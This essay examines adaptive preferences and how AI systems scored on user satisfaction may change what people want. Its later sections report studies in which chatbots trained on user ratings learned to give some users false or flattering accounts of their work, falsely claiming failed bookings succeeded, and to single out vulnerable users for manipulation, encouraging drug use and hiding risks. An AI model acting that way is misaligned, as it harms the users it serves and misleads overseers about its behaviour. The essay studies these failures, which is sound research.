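*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's work, uses the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting people's claims, or what they are owed, in proportion to their strength. On this view, the village women could have a strong claim to a school even if they only weakly wanted one, and fairness would depend on the claim. But someone would have to judge how strong the claim was, and the women themselves would tend to understate it.

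Public justification helps up to a point. It would require developers to justify to Meena a principle that gave her little because she asked for little. That is a stronger demand than keeping her satisfied, since it is hard to think of a good reason to offer her. But if the test is whether she actually accepts the principle, she may accept it too readily.

### Norms for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by AI systems to agree on norms for each role the systems play. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. They suggest that a good assistant stays uncertain about what its user wants, helps her make informed choices, lets her values develop without manipulating her, and respects other people. The assistant would still use her preferences to decide how to help her within these standards.

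Proceduralists think it is easier to agree on norms than on how to compare everyone's preferences. Where no agreement exists, developers could sometimes use norms that the parties would have agreed to in a negotiation. Where a system has little effect on outsiders, people who disagree can each use their own system. The hard cases are systems that seriously harm others. For these, the proposal relies on the parties' interest in avoiding the worst outcomes, for instance by agreeing on minimum safety standards.

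The definition of a fair agreement matters greatly to someone who asks for little. One definition that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider is that everyone gains compared with a fair starting point. Suppose that Meena and a neighbour are dividing ten hours a week with an AI tutor, and that neither gets any hours unless they agree. Under a standard rule from bargaining theory, they choose the division that maximises the product of their gains. If each gains 1 unit from every hour, they get five hours each, for a product of 25. If Meena has come to want only two hours and gains nothing from the rest, she gets two and her neighbour gets eight, for a product of 16. Both gain and are content, but Meena gets three fewer hours because of her low expectations.

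They favour a more demanding standard: the norms must be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. That is better for Meena, because she could have good reason to reject the eight-to-two split even if she never thinks to. They also discuss giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly in cases of serious disagreement. This would protect people who know that something harms them and say so forcefully, but Meena's difficulty is that she does neither.

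The focus on roles has an advantage that doesn't depend on how hard she bargains. A good adviser mentions opportunities that a client hasn't asked about. Schools, parents and universities could agree that any college adviser, including the chatbot that learned to leave out the Pell Grant, must tell all applicants about aid they may qualify for. A student who had never expected to go to college would then hear about the grant without asking. Similarly, a norm against secretly training storytelling chatbots on reading time would protect Daniel without anyone having to decide whether novels are better than flattering stories.

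These norms work only if someone at the negotiation proposes them. Meena needn't be that person, but somebody there has to think that people like her should get more than they ask for.

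## Whether deprivation lowers what people want

Philosophers have mostly used single cases to answer the factual question of how many people are like Meena. Researchers who studied larger numbers of people have variously measured reported health, satisfaction with life, aspirations and preferences. Suppose a farm worker has a bad knee. She may tell an interviewer that her health is fine, say she is satisfied with her life and have given up hope of walking without pain, yet accept a free operation on the day a clinic offers one. Her reported health, satisfaction and aspirations would all have adapted to the knee, but she would still prefer a sound one. Rules for defining a collective target usually count preferences, while most of the evidence concerns the other three.

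### Widows and widowers in Singur

The figures Sen made famous concern reported health. Researchers from the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health collected them in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, when Bengal had just been through a severe famine. Lal and Seal published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949), and Sen used them in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) and elsewhere. In the survey, 48.5 percent of widowers said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5 percent of widows. For indifferent health alone, the figures were 45.6 percent and zero.

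Subtracting the second pair of figures from the first shows that 2.9 percent of widowers and 2.5 percent of widows called themselves ill. The two groups hardly differed on illness, which often has clear signs, but they differed enormously on the vaguer category. This fits Sen's explanation that the widows expected too little to think middling health worth mentioning.

The explanation requires that the widows were in fact no healthier than the widowers. Sen had general reasons to think so. *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen, 1987) cites studies from India and Bangladesh that found a bias against women in nutrition, medical care and survival, and notes that India had only 935 females for every 1,000 males in 1981. But Sen also mentions that observers had often reported that a rural Indian woman might find a question about her own welfare unintelligible, or answer it for her whole family.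 A widow who answered for her family would not have revealed what she thought of her own health, or whether she would have turned down a doctor.

The pattern did not hold in India's National Sample Survey of 2004, where illness was 13 percent more common among older widows than among older widowers. Practices that stigmatise widows have declined in many parts of India, as Bloom (2025) notes, so widows may have become more willing to mention an illness, or Singur may have been unusual from the start.

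Sen made a similar comparison between Indian states in a 2002 article in the *British Medical Journal*. Kerala had the longest life expectancy, about 74 years, and nearly all its young people could read, but it also had by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, where lives were shorter and schools and clinics were poor, had the lowest. Sen concluded that people with education and access to doctors are better at noticing what is wrong with them. The difference could also arise because a population that lives longer has more old people in it, and because doctors give people names for their complaints. When S. V. Subramanian and colleagues compared individuals across India in 2009, they found that less educated people tended to report worse health, the opposite of what the state averages suggest.

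### Does satisfaction recover in poverty?

If people adapted to being poor, their satisfaction should fall when they become poor and then climb back while the poverty lasts. Clark, d’Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, looked for this recovery in surveys that followed almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Life satisfaction fell when people were poor, more so the poorer they were, and barely recovered while they stayed poor, whatever had caused their poverty.

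People do adapt to some other things. In sixteen years of British data, Clark and Georgellis found in *Back to baseline in Britain* that life satisfaction returned quickly and completely to its earlier level after marriage, divorce, widowhood and the birth of a child, but not after unemployment. Earlier data from the same survey suggest that people get used to income gains more than to losses. People whose incomes had risen to a given level over several years were no more satisfied with their finances than people who had been at that level throughout, while people whose incomes had fallen to it were less satisfied.

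Even adaptation to gains is disputed. Kaiser (2020), in *People do not adapt*, found no adaptation to income in German data for 1984 to 2015 or in British data for 1996 to 2017. He argues that earlier researchers mistook an effect of household size for a fading effect of income, because having more people to support lowers satisfaction slightly at first and more as the years pass.

These results are evidence against the idea that poor people are content, at least in rich countries. A government that maximised reported satisfaction would still count poor Germans as badly off. The results are weaker evidence about the people Sen had in mind. Many of the Germans had been better off before they became poor, which makes them more like Elster's fox than like a woman who has been deprived since childhood. If someone had come to want less before her first interview, the panel would record a steady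 level of satisfaction but not how it came about.

### A changed want or a changed scale

Satisfaction scores are also hard to interpret because each person has to decide what a 5 out of 7 means. Köke and Perino (2017), in *For “better” or “worse”*, describe a person's answer as f(u(A)), where A is her situation, u represents how she ranks it against other situations, and f is how she turns that ranking into a number. If she marks 5 before a pay rise and 5 again three years after it, u may have changed because she no longer values the money. Or she may have changed f because a seven-point scale has too few steps to record a series of improvements.

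Köke and Perino tested how consistently people use the life satisfaction scale over time. They asked 800 Germans to recall the score they had given in a survey three months earlier, and only 20 percent got it right. They then compared the change in people's scores over a year with their direct answers about whether life had improved. In 117,244 British observations, the two measures agreed 45.5 percent of the time. The changes in scores showed people adapting to unemployment and to changes in income, but the direct answers showed no such adaptation.

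This is the best evidence here that satisfaction can adapt while preferences don't change. It doesn't show that preferences never adapt, because the direct question covers only one year and people answer it by their present standards. Meena could truthfully say that this year was no worse than the last even if her wants had changed over forty years. Köke and Perino also concede that the British question, whether people are "more satisfied" than a year ago, doesn't clearly elicit a preference.

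### What people think they need

Research on aspirations gives more support to the idea that people lower their expectations to fit their circumstances. Barr and Clark (2010), in *Do the poor adapt to low income, minimal education and ill-health?*, studied how much income, education and health people in South Africa thought necessary to get by and to live well. People thought less income was necessary if they had lower incomes themselves or if their neighbours had less. People with less schooling thought less schooling was necessary.

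Health showed the opposite pattern, with respondents thinking that more health was necessary to get by where more people nearby were ill or disabled. Perhaps seeing neighbours struggle had taught them how much harm illness does. Living with a deprivation doesn't always make it seem normal, and an account of adaptation that works for schooling may fail for health.

The findings on income and schooling are correlations, and people who thought schooling necessary may have got more of it for that reason. It is also unclear how closely the answers reflect what people want. In *A Multidimensional Analysis of Adaptation in a Developing Country Context*, an earlier version of the work, Barr calls the same findings evidence about aspirations. But someone can believe that four years of school are enough to get by and still want ten. In another South African survey, Clark and Qizilbash found that some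 people counted only the very badly off as poor. Many households were poor even by that standard.

Choices are closer to showing what people prefer. In the LibreTexts chapter on adaptive preferences, Ingrid Robeyns reports Tania Burchardt's analysis of British people born in 1970. Past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who had the chance to stay in full-time education did so. Burchardt interprets this as people adapting what they choose from the opportunities they have. But some of those pupils may have wanted to stay and left because their families needed a wage, a kind of trade-off Khader warns outsiders not to overlook.

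An experiment in the Dominican Republic shows how hard it can be to tell whether a choice reflects what people want, what they believe or how much money they have. The economist Robert Jensen found that boys in their last year of primary school greatly underestimated how much more they would earn with a secondary education. He told the boys in randomly chosen schools the actual figures. Over the next four years, those boys completed between 0.20 and 0.35 more years of school on average than the others. The gain came from boys in better-off families. Boys from the poorest households also raised their estimates but did not stay in school longer. A researcher who looked only at who left school might have concluded that all these boys cared little for education, when some did not know how much it would raise their earnings and others probably could not afford to stay.

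Robeyns quotes the development researcher David Clark, who concluded in 2009 that the evidence "only provides limited support for the adaptation argument". His conclusion still seems fair for studies that compare people at one point in time.

### Women leaders and cable television

A better test is to change what people can see or do and check whether their wants change. In 1993, India amended its constitution to reserve a third of village council leadership positions for women. West Bengal chose the villages at random, so those with and without a reserved position should have been alike in other ways. In a study published in 2012, Lori Beaman, Esther Duflo and colleagues surveyed adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents in 495 villages. They asked about education, marriage and work, including whether parents wanted a daughter to become a housewife.

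Parents wanted less for girls than for boys, and girls wanted less for themselves than boys did. This gap was 20 percent smaller among parents and 32 percent smaller among adolescents in villages that had had a woman leader for two terms than in villages that had never had a reserved seat. In the villages with women leaders, the gap in schooling between girls and boys had disappeared, and girls spent less time on housework. Job prospects for young women had not visibly improved, so the researchers concluded that the leaders mainly served as examples.

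An earlier paper from the same project, published in 2009, gives less support to the theory of adapted wants. Living under a woman leader corrected men's beliefs about how well women govern, but villagers still preferred male leaders.

Jensen and the economist Emily Oster followed households in 180 Indian communities between 2001 and 2003. Cable television arrived in 21 of these communities during the study. After it arrived, women reported fewer situations in which they found it acceptable for a husband to beat his wife. Fewer women wanted their next child to be a son, and women reported more say in household decisions. Some of these effects were as large as the difference between women whose schooling differed by about five years. Cable companies do not choose villages at random, but Jensen and Oster found no sign that attitudes in these villages were already changing before cable arrived.

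Some women may just have learned from television which answers educated people give. This is less likely to be the full explanation because behaviour also changed. Birth rates fell in the television study, and girls got more schooling in the villages with women leaders.

Contentment is poor evidence that a person's wants have adapted to deprivation, because it has many possible causes. A contented woman may have what she would choose anyway, may have stopped fretting about what she can't get, or may have a modest idea of what "satisfied" means. If people's wants change after they are exposed to new possibilities, that rules out some of these explanations. For example, if girls in otherwise similar villages want more once they have seen a woman in charge, then their earlier wants depended partly on what they had been able to see. The word "adaptive" refers to this dependence, which researchers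 cannot detect just by surveying contented people.

Baber can accept all this and say that the girls preferred a career all along but hadn't thought one possible. Aspirations mix wants with beliefs about what is feasible, so her explanation fits the village study quite well. It fits the television study less well, because a woman who hopes for a son is ranking two outcomes that are equally possible. Even so, the programmes may have changed a belief, if she had assumed that only a son could support her in old age and then saw daughters who earn. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could ask women before and after exposure which option they would take if they were guaranteed to get it. If they say "the school" before exposure, their preference has survived and they lack only the option. If they say so only afterwards, the preference itself has changed.

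Exposure also doesn't show whether the earlier or the later want was better. Preferring the later one requires a further argument, as with the videos that Nussbaum discusses.

### Disability

In 1999, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger published interviews with 153 people who had moderate or serious disabilities, 54.3 percent of whom described their quality of life as good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger called this the disability paradox, because most outsiders would have expected such lives to be bad. In 2011, Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues reported a survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed but conscious. Of the 65 who gave usable answers, 47 said they were happy. Many people did not reply to the survey, however, and unhappy people may have been less likely to reply.

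These findings are about satisfaction, which can adapt without a change in what people want. In 2005, Jason Riis and colleagues had 49 kidney patients on dialysis and 49 healthy people record their moods many times over a week, and found no evidence that the patients were less happy. Yet many people on dialysis wait years for a transplant. They still want a working kidney, so a count of preferences would reflect the loss that a measure of mood would miss.

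The preference is different for other disabilities. Many Deaf people, for instance, say they would not choose to hear. Treating this like the village women's indifference to school would be the kind of dismissal that worries Begon. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues, in a 2009 article and in *The Minority Body* (2016), that such a dismissal is circular. People adjust to all sorts of facts about themselves, and nobody discounts what they say for that reason alone. To call an adjustment a distortion, critics must assume that the person has adjusted to something bad, when the testimony was supposed to help answer whether disability is bad for people.

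Barnes allows that deprivation can distort preferences, but she wants a reason to think it has done so in a given case, and that reason can't rest on the observer's conviction that the person's life must be bad. Without that requirement, someone who thought being gay was a misfortune could dismiss every contented gay person's preferences as distorted.

The argument is persuasive against a definition like Khader's, which requires a preference to conflict with basic flourishing. To apply that definition to a Deaf woman, someone must first decide whether she is flourishing. The argument is less persuasive against Elster's test, which depends only on whether the want would change if the options did. But that test sometimes gives an answer nobody can use. Dylan Smith and colleagues found in 2006 that people who currently had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste, rated life with one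 more highly than people whose colostomies had been reversed. Both groups had lived with and without a colostomy. The current patients may have adapted, or the former ones may have remembered it as worse than it was. Their disagreement resembles Elster's example of city and country life, and it doesn't show whose view is distorted.

If contentment were the only evidence, Barnes's argument would apply equally to the contented poor. But the women of Andhra Pradesh did not want to go back once their conditions improved, which showed, without anyone overruling them, that they had been missing something. Many disabled people also know well what life is like without their disability, some from having lived it, and still deny that their own lives are worse. Researchers who rely on such comparisons must be ready to accept that answer too.

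### How many adapted preferences it takes

The designs differ in what they could reveal even if researchers carried them out perfectly:

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One survey of health or contentment | That a group complains less than its circumstances suggest | Whether its wants, its standards or its willingness to complain differ |
| Following the same people through hardship | Whether satisfaction recovers | Adaptation before the first interview, and changes in how people use the scale |
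| Asking people to compare two situations they have lived in | Which one they now prefer | Whether they would have preferred it before |
| Introducing a new example or option | That wants or beliefs depended on its absence | Which of the two changed, and whether for the better |

None of them shows what share of a population has adapted preferences. That share matters more when a vote is close. In a vote between two options, adaptation reverses the result when the number of people who switch sides exceeds half the winner's lead. Among 1,000 voters, that takes 21 people if the split would otherwise have been 520 to 480, and 201 if it would have been 700 to 300.

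When strengths of preference count, the result also depends on how far each person's preference has moved. In the village that could afford a road or a school, the school began 200 points ahead. Each woman went from preferring the school by 8 points to preferring the road by 1, a change of 9. The school therefore loses its lead once 23 of the 40 women have adapted, even if the other 17 still want it as much as before.

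The Indian experiment allows a rough estimate of how many people's preferences have adapted. Suppose that 70 percent of boys and 40 percent of girls want to stay at school, and that girls respond to the example of a woman leader as strongly as those Beaman and colleagues studied. The gap would close by 32 percent, which would change the minds of about 10 girls in 100, or 5 voters in 100 if half the voters are girls. That would change the result only if the vote was closer than about 55 to 45. Two terms of one woman's leadership may have undone only part of the adaptation, in which case more people's preferences have adapted than this estimate suggests.

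If Köke and Perino are right about scales, adding up ratings can also go wrong when nobody's preferences have adapted. The road won by 380 to 340 when the value of the school to each woman dropped from 10 to 4. It would win by the same margin if the women still wanted the school as much as before but now rated it 4 instead of 10.

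## Whether a system built to satisfy preferences will also change them

People who are deprived mostly learn to want less. An AI system can also lead people to want less, but it can create new wants too. Daniel could still read the long novels he used to love, but he developed a taste for flattering stories after a chatbot supplied them.

Unlike the women's lack of schooling, a chatbot may also change in response to what people think of it. Its developer may score it on how users react and then train it towards higher scores. If changing what users want raises the score, training will tend to strengthen whatever changed them, even if nobody intends this.

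Despite these differences, the original objection applies to both, since a rule that adds up present rankings counts a changed one like any other.

### A model of people who change

Researchers usually describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system is in some situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. The function that produces the rewards stays the same, so if it represents a person's preferences, those preferences can't change in the model.

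Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped that assumption. Their version, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world.
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person. Each one, written θ, covers anything that affects how they evaluate things, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences.
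- A, the actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to cognitive state θ′, if the system takes action a when they are in s and θ.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that a person in cognitive state θ would assign to that action and its result. There is one such function for every θ.

A system built to satisfy a person's preferences can change the person as well as the world. The person can also evaluate in one frame of mind what happens to them in another. For example, someone sober can have views about how a bartender should treat them when they are drunk.

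Carroll and colleagues measure influence against a baseline in which the system does nothing. A scoring method gives the system an incentive to influence a person if every policy that scores best makes the person's cognitive states develop differently than they would under that baseline. This definition includes unintended side effects. "Doing nothing" is sometimes hard to define, since a news feed has to put something at the top.

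### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can either show him one, which makes him a believer or keeps him one, or do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary state of mind. The rewards below come from a second example, which they describe as mathematically identical.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
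|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob's reward | 10 | −100 |
| Believing Bob's reward | −100 | 100 |

Suppose we score each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. If the system does nothing for H steps, the total is 10H. If it shows him a conspiracy theory at every step, ordinary Bob gives the first one −100, and believing Bob gives each later one 100. The total is −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200.

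| Number of steps | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From the third step on, turning Bob into a believer yields a net gain in reward. After ten steps of conspiracy theories, the total is 800, which adds one step scored by ordinary Bob to nine scored by believing Bob. But neither Bob would give all ten steps that score. Ordinary Bob would give them −1,000 and believing Bob would give them 1,000.

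The figure of −100 may be too mild if ordinary Bob really hates the idea of becoming a believer, but changing it to −10,000 only delays the result, as influence then becomes worthwhile from step 113. Ordinary Bob could choose a more negative figure whenever the system has longer to work, but Carroll and colleagues point out that believing Bob could raise his own figures in response, and this would go on without end.

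### When influence pays

Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result about scoring each step by the preferences the person has at the time. It holds under these conditions:

- The numbers of states, cognitive states and actions are finite, and chance plays no part.
- The person has two possible cognitive states and starts in the uninfluenced one.
- The person reaches the influenced state only if the system takes a particular action in a situation it can reach.
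- Once influenced, the person can't change back.

Suppose some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step from the influenced person than any policy could earn without ever influencing them, and the gap exceeds some fixed positive amount. Then, over a long enough period, every best policy influences the person.

The proof works because the loss from influence comes once, while the benefit keeps growing. For Bob, the first conspiracy theory loses 110 compared with doing nothing (−100 instead of 10). Each later one gains 90, so two later ones more than make up for the loss. Bob's case doesn't quite meet the last condition, because he recovers when the system stops, but influence can still produce a net gain as long as the system keeps going.

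The theorem concerns the best policy, which a real training run may never find. It also doesn't show that the influence is bad. A tutor that brings a pupil to love mathematics could meet all of its conditions. The result depends on whether the influenced person gives higher rewards, so the best policy could favor leaving people adapted to deprivation. If reading would make Meena more critical of the services she uses, a system scored on her satisfaction might score higher by leaving her uninterested in evening classes.

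Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably solve the problem. It rules out influence that takes many steps and leaves less time to make up any reward lost while influencing someone, but it can also lead a system to ignore harm that appears later. A misleading headline gets a click now but loses the reader's trust afterwards, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid clickbait. However, a longer period also gives a system time to learn how to build a habit in its users.

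### Eight ways to score the system

If a person's preferences change, someone has to decide which ones to use for the score. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding and found a fault in each.

| Objective | Preferences that determine the score | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each step | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| Final | Those the person has at the end, applied to every step | Ignores all earlier objections to the influence |
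| Initial | Those the person has at the start | Can lock people into their old preferences, or push them into a life they come to hate |
| Natural-shift | Those the person would have had if the system did nothing | Gives up on helping people develop further, and can still reward harmful influence |
| Constrained | Those at each step, but the system must leave the person's development as it would have been | Often allows almost nothing except inaction |
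| Myopic | Those the person has now, for the next step only | Misses later harm and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One set that the designers treat as correct | Someone has to choose the set, and pursuing it can lead the person away from it |
| Pareto-efficient with unambiguous desirability | Every set the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

If Bob starts out ordinary, the real-time objective favours making him a believer when applied over three or more steps. The final objective favours this even over a single step, because Bob as a believer rates his own conversion at 100. Under the initial and myopic objectives, the system leaves ordinary Bob as he is, but if he already believes at the start, it keeps him a believer.

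A system that ignores future preferences can still have a reason to change them, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. A system that follows his initial preferences encourages him to write, and keeps encouraging him after he has come to rate every day as a poet at −10. A system with the natural-shift objective does the same, because without its influence he would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

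Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is one of the privileged objectives. There is nothing wrong with it if the designers choose the right preferences and the system behaves well, but it is hard to know which preferences are the right ones.

The last objective is the most cautious. A policy is unambiguously desirable if, for every θ the person could reach, its expected total reward under R_θ is at least as high as that of doing nothing. The system picks a Pareto-efficient policy from those that pass this test, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one set of preferences and at least as good by all the rest. This would allow a tutor that both the bored pupil and the keen one approve of. But ordinary Bob prefers inaction to any policy that ever shows him a conspiracy theory, so only inaction passes in his case.

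Current training methods resemble several of these objectives. A recommender system that learns from clicks over many steps is close to the real-time objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Training a chatbot on ratings is closer to the final objective, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. Both comparisons are simplified. The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice.

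### The same numbers, a different story

The second example uses the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She rates a nudge −100 when tired and 100 when energised. When energised, she even wants the trainer to nudge her on days when she is tired and will resent it.

Many people would approve of the nudge and disapprove of what happens to Bob. But the two cases have the same states, actions, probabilities and rewards, so a rule based only on these must treat them alike, and it will get at least one wrong if the right answers differ. Someone who thinks a tired woman has a right to peace could avoid this conclusion by opposing both kinds of influence, but that would also rule out a good deal of ordinary coaching.

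One could also object that the model leaves out what distinguishes the cases. For instance, conspiracy theories are usually false, and Diana may have bought the trainer herself. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate the cases, but doubt that designers could record everything relevant. Their reply seems right, and it limits the result, since a formal rule might still work if it had more information than how much each self likes each action. But someone would have to decide what information to add.

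An objectivist would add that exercise is good for Diana. A defender of corrected preferences would ask how the change came about. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. It proposes that researchers study "preference-change preferences", which are people's preferences about how their own preferences form. Diana might want the trainer to push her when she is lazy, while Bob might object to a feed that picks whatever keeps him clicking. Carroll and colleagues agree that it could help to add such preferences to their model, which currently can't express them directly.

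These preferences can change too. Believing Bob may be grateful to the feed for opening his eyes. As Keswani and colleagues found with the kidney choices, we need to know why someone's answers changed before we can decide which ones a system should follow. Asking believing Bob whether he approves of the change won't tell us why his preferences changed.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that trying to avoid influence altogether is a mistake, because any system that people use for long will affect what they want. They criticise the last of the eight objectives for defaulting to inaction, which they say always satisfies it. That is slightly too strong, because inaction fails the objective whenever another policy is better by some preferences and worse by none. But they are right that the objective would often leave the system with nothing to do.

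Their alternative is to estimate a person's well-being, including objective flourishing as well as satisfied preferences, and to improve it within limits on how the system may change the person. They divide preferences into layers, from momentary urges through goals and identity to lasting values. One limit concerns conflict between the layers:

Σ γᵗ D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε

D measures how far the layers disagree at time t, given the person's preferences θₜ and situation sₜ. γ can give later conflict less weight, and ε is the most conflict the designers will allow. Another limit restricts how much the person, looking back at the end, would reject what happened.

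These limits would catch some bad cases. If a video app feeds a student's urges while she fails the exams she cares about, the first total rises. But Bob could be a perfectly consistent conspiracy theorist who looks back with approval, so both limits could allow his conversion. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and on distorted beliefs, and ruling out Bob's conversion would depend mostly on those.

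The limit on inner conflict, ε, could also block help that someone needs. When Vasanti came to see her husband's beatings as a violation of her rights, her daily habits may have conflicted badly with her new idea of herself for a while. A system with a low ε might have avoided raising the subject.

### Making sixty into a hundred

Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could describe a whole society if the group's aggregated preferences replaced one person's, but they don't work through an example. Suppose that 60 people want option X, 40 want option Y, and a system scores one point for each person who gets what they want. Choosing X scores 60 and choosing Y scores 40. If the system can change minds, it could first persuade the 40 to want X, then choose X and score 100.

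It could also persuade the 60 X supporters to want Y, and that would score 100 too. Its choice may depend on who is easier to persuade. Suppose converting each Y supporter lowers the score by 0.9 points and converting each X supporter lowers it by 0.3. Converting the minority leaves 100 − 36 = 64 points, while converting the majority leaves 100 − 18 = 82. The system would score highest by choosing Y, which most people didn't originally want, because X supporters were easier to persuade.

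Harsanyi's theorem supports maximising a sum of utilities, but it takes those utilities as given before the choice, so it does not show that persuading the minority improves the outcome. If we use the original preferences, X scores 60 whether or not the system persuades anyone, because the other 40 people originally preferred Y. If we use the preferences people have after the minority's conversion, X scores 100 and Y scores 0. The claim that persuasion raised the score from 60 to 100 takes one number from each set of preferences. It therefore also assumes that we may compare satisfaction across different sets of preferences and that more satisfaction is always better.

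The premise matters for the village that could afford either a road or a school. The utilitarian condemned the deprivation there by comparing whole histories, which also meant comparing satisfaction across different preferences. If she relies on such comparisons to show that the deprivation was bad, she needs another reason to reject persuasion when it produces more total satisfaction.

She might reasonably accept the higher total and say that a society in which everyone gets what they want is a happy one. Good arguments in an honest public debate could also move a group from 60 to 100, but the total would be the same if the system had lied to them.

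A total that mixes preferences can even go against everyone's judgement. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a person in their ordinary state rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, they rate being left alone at 25 and further influence at 20. Both selves prefer being left alone. Yet over three steps, leaving them alone scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A sum that switches between preferences can therefore violate Harsanyi's requirement that the social ranking respect unanimity.

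A system has an incentive to change people's preferences if it is scored on how satisfied they end up. It has no such incentive if a committee counts votes once and carries out the result, because an option with a 60 to 40 majority wins whether or not the minority is converted. Scoring the system against people's initial preferences removes the incentive, but it brings back the danger of locking those preferences in.

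Someone who controls the system and cares only about getting Y would need to convert just 11 of the X supporters to win a vote by 51 to 49. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models a ruling elite that can shift public opinion before majority votes, at a cost that AI reduces. The elite may prefer an almost evenly divided public, because it can then change the majority at little cost whenever its own priorities change. A system that maximises satisfaction would instead push towards agreement. In both cases public preferences are themselves being adjusted, so they can't serve as an independent check on the policy.

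Giving each person a separate AI model would avoid adding up preferences but would not remove the incentive to change them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours this approach but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives gradually become its users' preferences. A model with detailed information about one user could do this more precisely than a model of the average user.

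### What a click is worth

The calculations so far treat a satisfied preference as a benefit. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) question this assumption for recommender systems in *Like It or Not*. Researchers commonly describe these systems as estimating users' preferences to recommend items that are good for those users. This justification works only if the data reveal preferences and satisfying those preferences makes users better off. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare relate, and that it relies on economic theories that later work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences has undermined.

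Their criticism would matter even if no recommender changed anyone's wants. Daniel might open a story because he liked it, because it was at the top of the screen or because he was avoiding work, and his click doesn't show which. If the system also changes his taste, a designer who says it still gives him what he prefers must argue both that his clicks show what he now prefers and that getting it is good for him.

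### Models trained to win approval

Whether ordinary training would find such strategies is an empirical question. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, whom other language models played. The chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, trained it towards the best-rated replies and away from the worst-rated, and repeated the process. They used four kinds of conversation:

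- Users tempted by drugs, violence or theft talked to a therapy chatbot and rewarded it for supporting them. It learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. The chatbot learned to claim success or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more of them went ahead.
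- Users asked political questions. The chatbot came to agree strongly with their views, even extreme ones.

At first every user was "gameable", meaning harmful behaviour could win their approval. The researchers then reduced the share of gameable users to 2 percent for the therapy chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, giving everyone else suitable advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity were no worse than before training. A developer who looked at average satisfaction would have seen an improvement.

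Adding safety examples to the training data did little to make the therapy chatbot safer, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about success but led it to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

These experiments are good evidence that training on approval can produce manipulation and deceit, but weaker evidence that it changes what people want. The therapy users already wanted the drugs, and the chatbot learned to agree with them. The users asking for advice come closest to changing, since they began undecided, but the researchers call that set-up unrealistic. The conversations were also only one or two steps long. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful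 behaviour didn't rise significantly further, so the experiments don't test the long-run influence the theorem describes.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of the settings with eleven models and made half the simulated users gameable. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than the rest. Larger models tended to exploit gameable users less when acting as therapy chatbots (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more when giving general advice (0.81) or answering political questions (0.72).

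To find out why, they made the advice setting more like the therapy one. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between larger size and greater exploitation. The pattern resembled the one in the therapy setting only after they also explicitly described the vulnerable users and removed differences in how the two groups wrote. Larger models seem to respond better to a plain warning that someone is vulnerable, but they are also better at spotting and exploiting users whose tone suggests they want approval.

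Safety training mattered more than size alone. In the therapy setting, two models with 7 billion parameters and no safety training behaved about as badly as the smallest models that had been safety-trained. Eshuijs and colleagues used a method that trains a model only on replies it already tends to give, so safety training may have kept harmful replies from coming up. Their largest model had 14 billion parameters, and they leave open whether the most advanced models would show the same pattern.

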